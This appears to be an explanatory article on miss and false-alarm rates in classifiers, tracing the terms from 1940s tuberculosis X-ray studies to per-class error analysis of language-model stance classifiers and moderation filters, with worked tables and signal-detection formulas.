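# Unequal error rates in AI classifiers: from stance classification to the auditing of moderation and misuse filters

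## The two error rates of a yes-or-no test

A classifier is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that sorts items into classes. The simplest classifiers answer a yes-or-no question. A screening test for tuberculosis separates people who seem to have the disease from people who do not, and a moderation filter on a social platform separates posts that may contain hate speech from other posts. Companies that run AI chatbots use similar filters to look for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. The class that a classifier is meant to find is called positive, even when it contains something unwelcome such as tumours or death threats, and everything else is called negative.

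A yes-or-no classifier can make two kinds of error: a miss, when it fails to flag a positive item, and a false alarm, when it flags a negative one. The two errors tend to hurt different people, and a classifier can make one far more often than the other. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not distinguish between them.

### One example in a two-by-two table

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages, 100 are harmful. A filter flags 60 of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones. Each message falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the filter flags it.

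| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 hits | 40 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 false alarms | 9,801 correctly left alone | 9,900 |
| Total | 159 | 9,841 | 10,000 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a rate within one class. The filter flagged 60 of the 100 harmful messages, so its sensitivity is 60% and its miss rate is 40%. It did not flag 9,801 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so its specificity is 99% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. Sensitivity and miss rate add to 100%, as do specificity and false-alarm rate, so one number from each row is enough. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the filter's two class-conditional error rates. Each is the share of items truly in one class that the classifier gets wrong, so items in the other class don't affect it.

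The vocabulary varies by field. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" or "detection rate", and statisticians often call the miss rate the "false negative rate" and the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate". Even people who work with the medical terms, "sensitivity" and "specificity", can find them hard to keep apart. Language Log's *Biomedical nerdview* reports that when biomedical researchers were informally asked what the two terms mean, the most common answer was that they always have to look them up.

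Dividing down a column answers a different question. The filter flagged 159 messages and 60 of those were harmful, so its precision is 60/159, or 38%. Medical writers call this the positive predictive value. A moderator who works through the flagged messages will find that about five in eight are harmless, although the filter wrongly flags only one harmless message in a hundred. The two figures are compatible because harmless messages are so much more numerous. Prevalence, the share of all items that belong to the positive class, is only 1% here, and precision depends on it:

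precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Accuracy depends on prevalence too:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

In the example, accuracy is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.61%. Sensitivity has a weight of only 0.01, so the 40 missed messages barely lower the accuracy. A filter that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99%.

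The next table uses the same filter, with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and changes only how many of the 10,000 messages are harmful.

| Prevalence | Harmful messages | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 50 | 98% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 87% | 95.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 38% | 98.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 100 | 6% | 99.0% |

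As harmful messages get rarer, accuracy climbs and precision collapses. The miss rate is 40% in every row. This is the attraction of rates within a class: they describe the filter, whereas precision and accuracy describe the filter together with the traffic it happens to meet. (The arithmetic does assume that the harmful messages stay equally hard to spot as their number changes, which real traffic need not respect.)

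Precision is still a useful measure. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argued that sensitivity and specificity should usually be used to describe a test against a reference standard (the labels treated as correct when counting errors), and that predictive values are more informative in actual screening. Someone deciding how many moderators to hire needs the precision. But finding out how much harmful material gets through requires the miss rate, which can't be measured by checking only flagged messages because all the misses are among the unflagged ones.

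The two error rates can differ widely, as they did for chest X-rays from township health centres in China. *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* compared local radiologists with a program, JF CXR-1 v3.0, using an expert panel's diagnosis as the reference standard. The panel found active tuberculosis in 76 films and none in 3,629. The radiologists flagged 25 of the 76 and raised 26 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 32.9% and a specificity of 99.3%. The program had a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 94.5%. From these figures, accuracy works out at 97.9% for the radiologists and 94.5% for the program, so the radiologists score higher despite missing two-thirds of the cases. A reader who called every film clear would have had about the same accuracy as the radiologists. The program raised nearly 200 false alarms, and whether its extra detections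 justify them depends on the burden of a second look and the harm of an untreated case, neither of which accuracy takes into account.

### Counting cases and finding them

All these rates presuppose that somebody knows which items are positive. In the study that made sensitivity and specificity familiar, nobody did.

During the Second World War the number of chest X-rays rose steeply, and the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which X-ray technique was best for finding tuberculosis (Lysen, *Errors and fallibility in radiology*). *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) analysed the resulting experiment. About 1,250 people, the entire population of a Veterans Administration institution, were X-rayed on four machines, one after another. Two machines produced miniature films, one produced a full-size paper negative, and one produced the full-size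 celluloid film that most doctors treated as the standard. Five specialists independently read every set of images, then reread the celluloid set two to three months later.

Yerushalmy, a biostatistician, wanted two measures for each technique: the probability of a correct diagnosis in positive cases, which he called sensitivity, and the probability of a correct diagnosis in negative cases, which he called specificity. Binney (2021), in *On the Origin of Sensitivity and Specificity*, traced the terms to blood tests for syphilis in the early twentieth century. Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, and many textbooks credit Yerushalmy with introducing them, though he himself described the pair as "the usual procedure".

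The number of "positives" on the same celluloid films ranged between 50 and 100, depending on the reader. One specialist, reader N, marked 59 celluloid films as positive and then missed between 24% and 30% of the same people on the other three techniques. But his first reading of the celluloid films had also missed 22% of the cases he called positive on his second reading of those films, so most of the other techniques' apparent weakness lay in the reading. Weber (1947), in *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques*, the editorial that opened the same journal issue, passed on a suggestion that at least two people should read every survey film.

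To get around this problem, Yerushalmy combined all the readings. Each person had 20, one by each of five readers for each of four techniques, and he counted a person as positive if at least 11 were positive. This gave 62 cases. With five readers, each technique could produce at most 310 positive readings for these people. The celluloid film, which was the standard, produced 250 and the other three techniques produced 259 each, so the standard had no advantage in finding disease. Yerushalmy admitted that the cut-off of 11 was arbitrary, but lowering it to six gave much the same result.

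The part of the paper that matters most for classifiers is a distinction Yerushalmy made, before giving any of these numbers, between two uses of a mass examination. One is counting, as when a health department wants to know how common an infection is and doesn't need names. Misses and false alarms then partly cancel, since each miss lowers the total by one and each false alarm raises it by one. The other use is finding the individuals who are sick, so that doctors can examine and treat them. The errors don't cancel in this case, because sending a healthy person for a second X-ray doesn't help a sick person who was sent home.

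If the message filter raised 40 false alarms instead of 99, it would flag exactly 100 messages, which is the true number of harmful ones. But it would be no better at stopping harmful material, because it would still deliver 40 harmful messages while holding up 40 harmless ones. A platform that publishes a good estimate of the share of hateful posts has therefore shown very little about its ability to catch them.

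The statistician Jerzy Neyman's discussion in the same issue allows a rough estimate of how much the X-ray readers' errors cancelled out. Neyman divided the films into three groups: healthy, moderately affected and heavily affected. He assumed that the five readers were equally skilled, that they never missed a heavily affected film, and that they had a fixed probability of classifying a film correctly in each of the other two groups. He then looked for the values that best reproduced the number of films with each count of positive readings, from zero to five. For three of the four techniques combined, he estimated that a single reading was right for 99.2% of healthy films and 53.9% of moderately affected ones, and that the three groups made up 92.6%, 5.3% and 2.1% of the films.

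By those estimates, about 93 of the 1,256 films would be diseased. A typical reader would catch 62 of them, miss 31, and wrongly flag 9 healthy films. The reader's total would be roughly 70 instead of 93, because the false alarms offset less than a third of the misses. The overall sensitivity of about 67% averages 100% for the obvious cases and slightly over 50% for the rest. The assumption of equal skill is hard to reconcile with the readers' counts, since some marked up to twice as many films as others, though Neyman's model fit the counts tolerably well.

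### Why one number will not do

Yerushalmy held that sensitivity matters more than specificity in practical work, and he left specificity for another publication. In his table, 171 people had between one and five positive readings out of 20, and most of them were presumably healthy. Among these people, the 35-millimetre miniature film drew 109 positive readings and the celluloid film 50. The two techniques were about equally good at finding disease, but the small film seems to have produced about twice as many false alarms. Neyman similarly estimated that the 35-millimetre technique wrongly flagged 1.7% of healthy films, compared with 0.8% for the other three techniques combined.

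Berkson (1947), in *Cost-Utility as a Measure of the Efficiency of a Test*, made the general point in the same year that judging any procedure that divides a population into two exclusive categories takes two numbers. He called them the test's utility, meaning its success in picking out members of the wanted category, and its cost, meaning the yield of false positives. Neither number is enough alone, because a useless filter can do perfectly on one of them. Flagging every message gives a sensitivity of 100%, and flagging none gives a specificity of 100%. Most real classifiers produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold, so their operators can always improve one figure by moving the threshold and accepting a worse result on the other.

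Berkson still derived a single figure, the mean cost rating, for test scores that follow a normal distribution. The terminology had evidently not settled, since the paper's abstract equates specificity with cost. More false positives therefore mean more "specificity", which is the reverse of Yerushalmy's usage and today's.

### More than two labels

Many classifiers choose among three or more labels. In stance classification, the program labels a text as for, against or neutral towards a stated target, such as a carbon tax. Each class has its own error rate, and language models recognise some stances better than others. The following figures are invented, with 100 texts in each class.

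| True stance | Labelled for | Labelled against | Labelled neutral | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 80 | 5 | 15 | 20% |
| Against | 10 | 55 | 35 | 45% |
| Neutral | 4 | 6 | 90 | 10% |

Overall accuracy is 75%, but none of the three classes has an accuracy of 75%. Items in each class can be given either of two wrong labels, whereas a yes-or-no test has only one wrong label for each class. Three labels therefore allow six kinds of error, each with its own rate, and k labels allow k(k − 1).

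The tally of supporters and opponents depends heavily on which wrong label the misread texts receive. The invented texts are evenly split between supporters and opponents, but the classifier reports 94 for and 66 against because it labels so many opposing texts "neutral". If it had instead labeled 35 of the misread opposing texts "for" and only 10 "neutral", the error rate for opposing texts would still be 45% and accuracy would still be 75%, but the tally would be 119 to 66, making an even split look like a large majority in favor.

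Treating one class as positive and merging the others always reduces such a table to a two-by-two. With "against" as the positive class, the miss rate is 45% and the false-alarm rate is 5.5% (11 of the 200 remaining texts). Both versions of the example give the same two rates, so merging is safe only when it doesn't matter which of the merged classes a text is assigned to.

### Social groups and noisy labels

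Two other problems are described in similar terms. The first is a difference in error rates between social groups. Lysen cites studies, including one on underdiagnosis in under-served patients, suggesting that programs that read chest X-rays may worsen existing gender and racial disparities in care. Here, a class is the true answer to the classifier's question, such as diseased or healthy, or harmful or harmless, while membership in a group is a fact about the person. Underdiagnosis of a group is the miss rate among its sick members, so it involves both class and group.

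Neither kind of inequality implies the other. If half of the 100 harmful messages are in English and half in Swahili, the filter's 40 misses could be 20 in each language, a miss rate of 40% for both, or 5 in English and 35 in Swahili, miss rates of 10% and 70%. The table for all messages is the same in both cases, and so is the gap between the 40% miss rate and the 1% false-alarm rate. An auditor who wants to compare languages has to divide the table by language.

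The second is class-dependent noise in training labels. Programs learn from examples that people have labelled, and people may mislabel one class more often than another. By Neyman's estimates, if a single reader of 1947 had labelled all 1,256 films for a program to learn from, about 31 of the 93 diseased films (33%) would have been labelled "healthy", and about 9 of the 1,163 healthy films (under 1%) would have been labelled "tuberculosis".

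Noise of this sort in the labels may well push a program towards misses, but the program's own error rates still need to be measured against better labels. If they were measured against the same reader's labels, each of the 31 overlooked films that the program correctly flagged would be counted as a false alarm.

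## Language models that recognise one stance better than another

A stance label (for, against or neutral) needs a stated target because one text can take different stances on different targets. A post that mocks Donald Trump is against Trump, may well be for his opponent, and is neutral on a carbon tax. Tone does not reliably indicate stance, since people often defend a cause in angry words. Researchers use the labels to estimate what people online think of a politician, a product or a policy.

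Until a few years ago, stance classification mostly meant training a program on hand-labelled examples. A large language model can classify stance without such examples. It receives an instruction, the target, the text and a list of permitted labels, and it replies with one of the labels. Researchers usually check its answers against labels that people gave to the same texts.

The third label, which datasets call "neutral", "none" or "neither", covers texts that fit nowhere else. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) told their models to use it for texts with no discernible stance, unrelated texts, texts that merely report information, and texts too ambiguous to place. Unrelated texts are easy to recognise and ambiguous ones are hard by definition, so how well a model does on "neutral" depends a good deal on which of these kinds of text a dataset contains.

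### A gap between stances or between candidates

In *POLITISKY24*, Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported error separately for each stance. They gathered posts by politically active users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, around the 2024 US presidential election, and wanted to label thousands of users' stances towards Trump and Kamala Harris as for, against or neither. To choose a model, they first tested several on 446 users sampled by the hashtags in their posts. Three experts read these users' posts and labelled their stances. For each user and candidate, the models used only the five posts that seemed most supportive and the five that seemed most opposed, which a search program had picked out.

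DeepSeek-V3 did best, with an accuracy of 81.2%. It agreed with the experts on 91.4% of the "against" cases, 75.7% of the "favor" cases and 66.8% of the "neither" cases. It therefore missed support almost three times as often as opposition, but the counts for each candidate make it doubtful that this gap means the model recognises opposition better.

| Target | Experts' label | Users | Model agreed | Miss rate |
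|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Against | 390 | 362 | 7% |
| Trump | Favor | 16 | 14 | 13% |
| Trump | Neither | 39 | 16 | 59% |
| Harris | Against | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| Harris | Favor | 219 | 164 | 25% |
| Harris | Neither | 176 | 127 | 28% |

Bluesky leans left, so nearly nine in ten "against" cases concern Trump and more than nine in ten "favor" cases concern Harris. Comparing the two stances therefore largely means comparing the two candidates, and the model did better on opinions about Trump, both favorable and unfavorable. When the stances are compared separately for each candidate, the gap shrinks from almost 16 percentage points to about 5. The sample includes only 16 Trump supporters and 50 Harris opponents, so the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

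"Neither" is still the worst class when the results are split by candidate, and for Trump the model mislabelled more than half of the users in it. Its most common mistake was to label such users "favor". According to Rostami and colleagues, this typically happened when a user quoted a candidate or passed on good news about a campaign without endorsing it. On Trump, the model's accuracy across all three labels was 88.1%, compared with 87.6% for a program that always answered "against".

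These rates may make the model look better than it is, because people who use political hashtags probably state their views more plainly than others. But some of the misses are debatable. Rostami and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the disagreements to posts that allow more than one reading. For example, one user planned to vote for Harris while saying they hated her. The model answered "favor" and the experts had chosen "neither", but it isn't obvious that the experts were right.

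### The least possible miss rate

Classifiers can do badly on common classes as well as rare ones, and *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) describes a case in which this happened with the largest class. Kotte gave three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct (each with about seven billion parameters), 280 tweets about abortion to label as "against", "favor" or "none". By the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, 16.4% supported it and 16.1% did neither. Given a plain instruction, Zephyr labelled only 27.9% of the tweets "against", while Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% that way.

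Kotte published these totals without a miss rate for each stance, but the totals are enough to calculate a minimum miss rate for "against". Zephyr applied the "against" label to 78 tweets, but 189 were truly "against". Even if all 78 labels were correct, Zephyr missed the other 111 opposing tweets, or 59%. By the same reasoning, Mistral and Qwen each missed at least 66 of the 189, or 35%.

In general, if p is the true share of a class and q is the share of items to which the classifier gives that label, then

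miss rate ≥ (p − q) / p

The two sides are equal only if the classifier never applies the label wrongly. Every false alarm takes up one of the labels that the calculation generously counted as a hit. With a false-alarm rate f, the exact figure is

miss rate = (p − q) / p + f × (1 − p) / p

If Zephyr wrongly labelled a tenth of the remaining 91 tweets "against", for example, its miss rate would be about 63%.

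Kotte tried three other instructions. One described the model as a responsible assistant committed to safety and fairness, one described it as a mere labelling function, and one let it reason briefly before answering. The table gives the lowest possible miss rate on "against" for each.

| Model | Plain | Safety | Labelling function | Brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 59% | 63% | 58% | 56% |
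| Mistral | 35% | 45% | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen | 35% | 32% | 30% | 40% |

No instruction brought any of these minimum miss rates below 20%, and none reduced the minimum for all three models. Brief reasoning reduced it a great deal for Mistral and raised it for Qwen. A model can also lower its minimum by raising more false alarms, so a lower minimum doesn't necessarily mean a lower miss rate. But the minimums are high enough to rule out rarity as a general explanation for the misses, since Zephyr missed most of the "against" tweets even though they made up two-thirds of the total.

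The totals don't set a minimum miss rate for "favor" or "none", so they don't show that the models did better on those classes. They show only that Zephyr put at least 111 opposing tweets into those two classes, mostly "none" by Kotte's account. The evidence also comes from only one topic, one platform and three small models, and Kotte warned against applying the rates to larger systems. He named the pattern "neutrality bias", but the same models made quite different errors on hate speech and offensive language, so it can't be a general tendency to choose noncommittal labels.

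### What a per-class F1 score leaves open

Larger and newer models do better, but studies of them seldom print miss rates. Most give an F1 score for each class instead:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (also called sensitivity). Li and colleagues tested several models on two sets of texts, VAST and ZS-CSD, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. VAST contains 3,006 English texts, each paired with a target. ZS-CSD contains 2,584 Chinese items, most of them exchanges between several speakers, in which the model must label the last message.

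| Dataset | Model | F1, against | F1, for | F1, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAST | GPT-5.6 | 78.25% | 73.95% | 82.05% |
| VAST | Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.35% | 70.26% | 77.91% |
| VAST | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.15% | 66.83% | 81.00% |
| ZS-CSD | GPT-5.6 | 79.49% | 82.70% | 58.67% |
| ZS-CSD | Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.78% | 77.50% | 63.99% |
| ZS-CSD | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.60% | 51.18% | 64.89% |

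GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 both score highest on "neutral" and lowest on "for" in the English texts, but this order reverses in the Chinese conversations.

F1 depends on false alarms as well as misses, so subtracting these scores from 100% does not give miss rates. The false alarms come from the other classes and grow with the size of those classes. An F1 of 58.67% is compatible with any miss rate from 0% to 58%.

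A model can have nearly equal miss rates on two opposed labels but different F1 scores. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 labelled posts from political discussions on Reddit as intellectually humble, intellectually arrogant or neutral. Humility is not a stance towards a target, but the task has the same form, with two opposed labels and a neutral one. Averaged over twenty runs, the model correctly labelled 59% of the humble posts and 58% of the arrogant ones. It labelled about 40% of each as neutral and almost never confused the two. The F1 score was 0.66 for humility but 0.56 for arrogance, because precision was 0.76 for humility and only 0.55 for arrogance. The model often labelled neutral posts as arrogant, sometimes because the writer had quoted somebody else's insult.

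D'Alonzo and colleagues described the classifier's error as almost symmetric and expected some of it to cancel when they averaged a user's posts. The classifier misses humble and arrogant posts at similar rates, but a larger share of its arrogance labels are false alarms. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of posts labelled with a class as a multiple of the true number. This is about 0.78 for humility and 1.05 for arrogance, so the classifier undercounts humble posts by roughly a fifth and slightly overcounts arrogant ones. This would make an average user look more arrogant than they are.

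Labels with similar F1 scores can also differ in how often the model misses them. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on auditing the codebooks that language models use for annotation, the F1 scores for one set of labels were all between about 0.67 and 0.75. One of those labels had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.82, so the model missed 18% of its cases. With those two values swapped, the F1 would be the same, but the model would miss 41%.

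For the Chinese conversations, the miss rates are partly recoverable, because Li and colleagues also counted how often each model confused each pair of labels. GPT-5.6 confused "neutral" with another label 620 times. Each of these errors was either a neutral text that it missed or a false alarm for "neutral", so 620 is the sum of misses and false alarms in the formula, and an F1 of 58.67% then implies 440 hits. The same calculation gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 742 hits. The dataset must therefore contain at least 742 neutral texts, and GPT-5.6 missed at least 302 of them, or 41%. It made 655 errors in all. That leaves at most 353 errors on the other 1,842 texts, or 19%. (If there are more neutral texts than 742, the first rate rises and the second falls.)

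On the same texts, DeepSeek, unlike GPT-5.6, recognised neutral texts better than those that took a side. There are at most 1,060 neutral texts, because GPT-5.6 labelled 440 correctly and missed at most 620. DeepSeek therefore missed at most 318 of them, or 30%, but it mislabelled at least 50%, to the nearest percent, of the texts that took a side. So the class with the higher error rate can depend on the model, even when the texts, target and reference labels are the same.

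### Confusion with "neutral"

The pair counts also show that most of the better models' errors involved "neutral". Of GPT-5.6's 655 errors on the Chinese conversations, only 35 swapped "for" and "against", and the other 95% involved "neutral". That share was 86% for Claude Sonnet 5, 74% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 61% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Two of the three possible pairs of labels include "neutral", so errors spread evenly over the pairs would give a share of 67%. GPT-5.6 and Claude are well above that, DeepSeek is only a little above it, and Qwen is below it. DeepSeek and Qwen had more basic trouble telling support from opposition.

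Models can mistake a stance for "neutral" or "neutral" for a stance, and which error they make affects counts of opinion. The small models in Kotte's study labelled opposing tweets "none", while DeepSeek-V3 classified Bluesky users as supportive when they had expressed no support. The instructions may explain some of the difference. D'Alonzo and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to choose "neutral" when in doubt, whereas Rostami and colleagues warned their model against choosing "neither" for users who mixed critical posts with milder ones.

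But some models tend towards "neutral" without any encouragement. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, asked five models to answer with one word, FAVOR or AGAINST, and Llama 3 still gave many neutral answers. Having a model review labels can have a similar effect. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model reviews a label and may revise it. On one set of posts about Covid-19, 80.5% of them neutral, the review improved the result for "neutral" by 15.9 percentage points and worsened it for both other stances. On two datasets with a better balance of classes, results also worsened for the classes that took a side. The review had mostly moved labels from one class to another, which looked like an improvement only where most texts were neutral.

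*A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) used BERTweet, a much smaller language model, further trained on labelled Telegram messages about the conflict. The paper gives enough counts to fill in a whole table.

| True stance | Labelled pro-Palestine | Labelled pro-Israel | Labelled neutral | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Palestine | 190 | 16 | 47 | 25% |
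| Pro-Israel | 28 | 185 | 40 | 27% |
| Neutral | 51 | 23 | 156 | 32% |

"Neutral" is again the worst class, and 79% of the errors involve it. The two sides have nearly the same miss rate, but the classifier labelled 269 messages pro-Palestinian and 224 pro-Israeli, when there were 253 of each. Most of this lean comes from neutral messages, 51 of which the model labelled pro-Palestinian and 23 pro-Israeli. It applied the pro-Palestinian label to 16% of the messages that weren't pro-Palestinian, and the pro-Israeli label to 8% of those that weren't pro-Israeli. A researcher who compared only the miss rates would have concluded that the classifier treated the two sides alike.

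The reference labels are least reliable at this same boundary. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a recheck of cases where a model disagreed with the human annotators. The annotators were wrong in 13 of 31 such cases for GPT-4o and 10 of 35 for o3-mini. GPT-4o did better largely because it often answered that a text contained no argument for either side. This was often right, because the text was hard to interpret without the discussion around it. Some of what studies count as drift towards "neutral" may therefore be correct. The recheck covered only disagreements, so it can't show how often model and annotator agreed on a wrong label.

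Trouble with "neutral" is common but not inherent to stance classification. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a clear exception, a classifier that sorts web documents by their position on a disputed question. Its developers fine-tuned RoBERTa, another small language model, and tested it on topics absent from the fine-tuning data. On 1,898 documents, it reached an F1 of 0.973 for "neutral", compared with 0.856 for "pro" and 0.848 for "con". Most of its errors were mistaking "pro" for "con" or the reverse.

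### Which side loses

The two opposing stances show no such regular pattern. Kotte's models missed much of the opposition to abortion, but in *MMDS-Bench*, a test of how people on X reply to one another, opposition was the stance models recognised best. Ding, He and colleagues (2026) collected 3,482 pairs of posts and replies, all containing images, and had twelve models classify each reply as agreeing with the post, disagreeing with it or doing something else, such as asking a question. Pooled together, the models mislabelled 20.7% of the disagreeing replies. They labelled 39.6% of the agreeing replies "disagree", so they missed at least that share of the agreement. The two classes are almost the same size (1,537 and 1,487 replies), so rarity can't explain the difference here either.

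The pooled figures give little information about the best model in the group, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an F1 of 85 for "agree" and 87 for "disagree". F1 scores don't determine miss rates, but these two are close enough to suggest that weaker models produced much of the gap. The benchmark is also poorly suited to detecting drift towards "neutral", since only 14 of the replies have that label.

Errors also vary by topic. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) broke down the errors of oss-120b, an open model, by subject. In 37.7% of its errors on the death penalty, the model labelled an argument in favour as an argument against, and in 21.2% it did the reverse. On other subjects, the most common type of error was different. These percentages are shares of errors, not error rates, so the first could be larger simply because the dataset contained more arguments in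 favour. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) measured stance bias and found more of it on some contested targets, including abortion, feminism, Trump and Hillary Clinton.

Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) made the most direct attempt to find out where such differences come from, in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*. They ran seven open models and GPT-3.5 on one dataset of news articles and two of tweets, with four prompts. They sorted the labelled stances by political lean, counting opposition to Clinton as right-leaning and opposition to Trump as left-leaning. In each dataset the models did significantly better on one lean than on the other, but the favoured lean varied between datasets. They found no significant differences between the models or between the prompts, and concluded that the data are the main source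 of the bias.

The first half of this result is solid and fits the reversal between VAST and ZS-CSD. The second half is weaker because each model contributed only twelve pairs of scores (three datasets times four prompts), so a real difference could easily go undetected. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two much later models, clearly differ on the same texts. Political lean is also not the same thing as stance. In one of the tweet datasets, Ng and colleagues counted only "against" labels as right-leaning and only "for" labels as left-leaning, so a model that simply found opposition easier to recognise would have looked politically biased.

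A researcher using a new model can reasonably expect many of its errors to involve "neutral", especially if the model is good at telling support from opposition. Whether it will miss more supporters or more opponents depends on the target, the texts, the model and the prompt, so the researcher can't predict this from the literature. They can only find out by counting the errors within each class on texts like the ones they plan to label.

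## Where unequal error rates come from

Counting the errors within each class may show that a filter misses half of all harmful messages, but it doesn't show how to fix the filter. If the operator set the threshold too high, lowering it is enough. If the filter gives harmful and harmless messages similar scores, only a better filter will help. If some harmful messages are hard for anyone to recognise because their senders use code words, the filter needs more context or examples of such messages. If the filter is a language model that rarely answers "hate speech" whatever the message, rewording the prompt may fix this.

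### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint sounds and lights, separates a badly placed threshold from weak discrimination. It assumes that the classifier gives every item a score and that scores vary within each class. In the simplest version, the scores of negative items follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of positive items follow a curve of the same width with a higher mean. The distance between the two means, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination. The classifier flags every item that scores above the threshold t. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then

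false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − d′)

| Separation (d′) | Threshold (t) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (midway) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 (midway) | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 1% | 25% |

The first three rows describe one classifier at three thresholds, so unequal error rates may be a deliberate choice. For example, a clinic that screens for a treatable cancer may accept a false alarm rate of 31% to reduce its miss rate to 7%. Equal rates don't show that a classifier is good. The classifier with a separation of 1 has equal rates, but it misses as many items as the one in the second row and raises more than four times as many false alarms.

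The last two rows fix the false alarm rate at 1%, as an operator with a lot of harmless traffic might have to. At a separation of 2, the classifier then misses 63% of positive items. Lowering the threshold would break the limit on false alarms, so to miss fewer, the operator needs a classifier that better separates positive items from negative ones. At a separation of 3, it misses 25%.

The calculation also works in reverse. If z is the inverse of Φ, then

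d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves is c, which is positive when the classifier flags sparingly and negative when it flags freely. Kotte published both error rates for his three small models on two tasks that involved detecting hate speech or offensive language in tweets, so we can calculate d′ and c for each.

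| Task | Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 1.5 | 0.1 |

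The miss rates range from 5% to 73%, but the separations range only from 1.2 to 1.5, so most of the difference between the models comes from where they set their thresholds. Moving the thresholds would not make any of the models accurate, however. With its threshold at the midpoint, Mistral would misclassify about 25% of hateful tweets and about 25% of harmless ones.

### Classes with hard members

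Assuming that both curves have the same width can hide the fact that some harmful messages are harder to detect than others. Suppose that half of all harmful messages are open threats, with a separation of 4 from harmless messages, and half are veiled threats, with a separation of 1. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the filter misses 5% of the open threats and 91% of the veiled ones, or 48% overall. It would have the same overall error rates if every harmful message came from a single class with a separation of about 2.4. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 raises the false-alarm rate to 6.7%, and the filter still misses 69% of the veiled threats. Neyman's estimates for the chest X-rays showed a similar mixture of obvious and doubtful cases.

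Real scores often have unequal spreads. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured the probability that three language models assigned to their own answers to factual questions. These scores were more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 test conditions. A d′ calculated from a single pair of error rates, like those in the table above, is therefore only approximate.

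Negative items can be hard too. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of logical premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. They made the invalid conclusions by editing valid ones, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. The classifier ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones in 99% of pairs when the edit was a negation, but in only 76% to 81% when the edit swapped one named thing for another. The same classifier would score much lower on a test set with many swaps.

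With three labels, a class can be hard simply because it lies between the other two. Suppose a stance classifier gives opposing texts an average score of −2, neutral texts 0 and supporting texts 2, with thresholds at −1 and 1. Opposing and supporting texts can each stray across one nearby border, and 15.9% of them do. Neutral texts can stray across two, so their error rate is 31.7%. Nearly every error involves "neutral", as it did for GPT-5.6 on the Chinese conversations. But moving the thresholds out to −1.4 and 1.4 lowers the error rate for neutral texts to 16% and raises it for the others to 27%, so which class comes out worst still depends on the thresholds. (The model leaves out the unrelated texts that datasets often also label "neutral".)

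### How training proportions move the threshold

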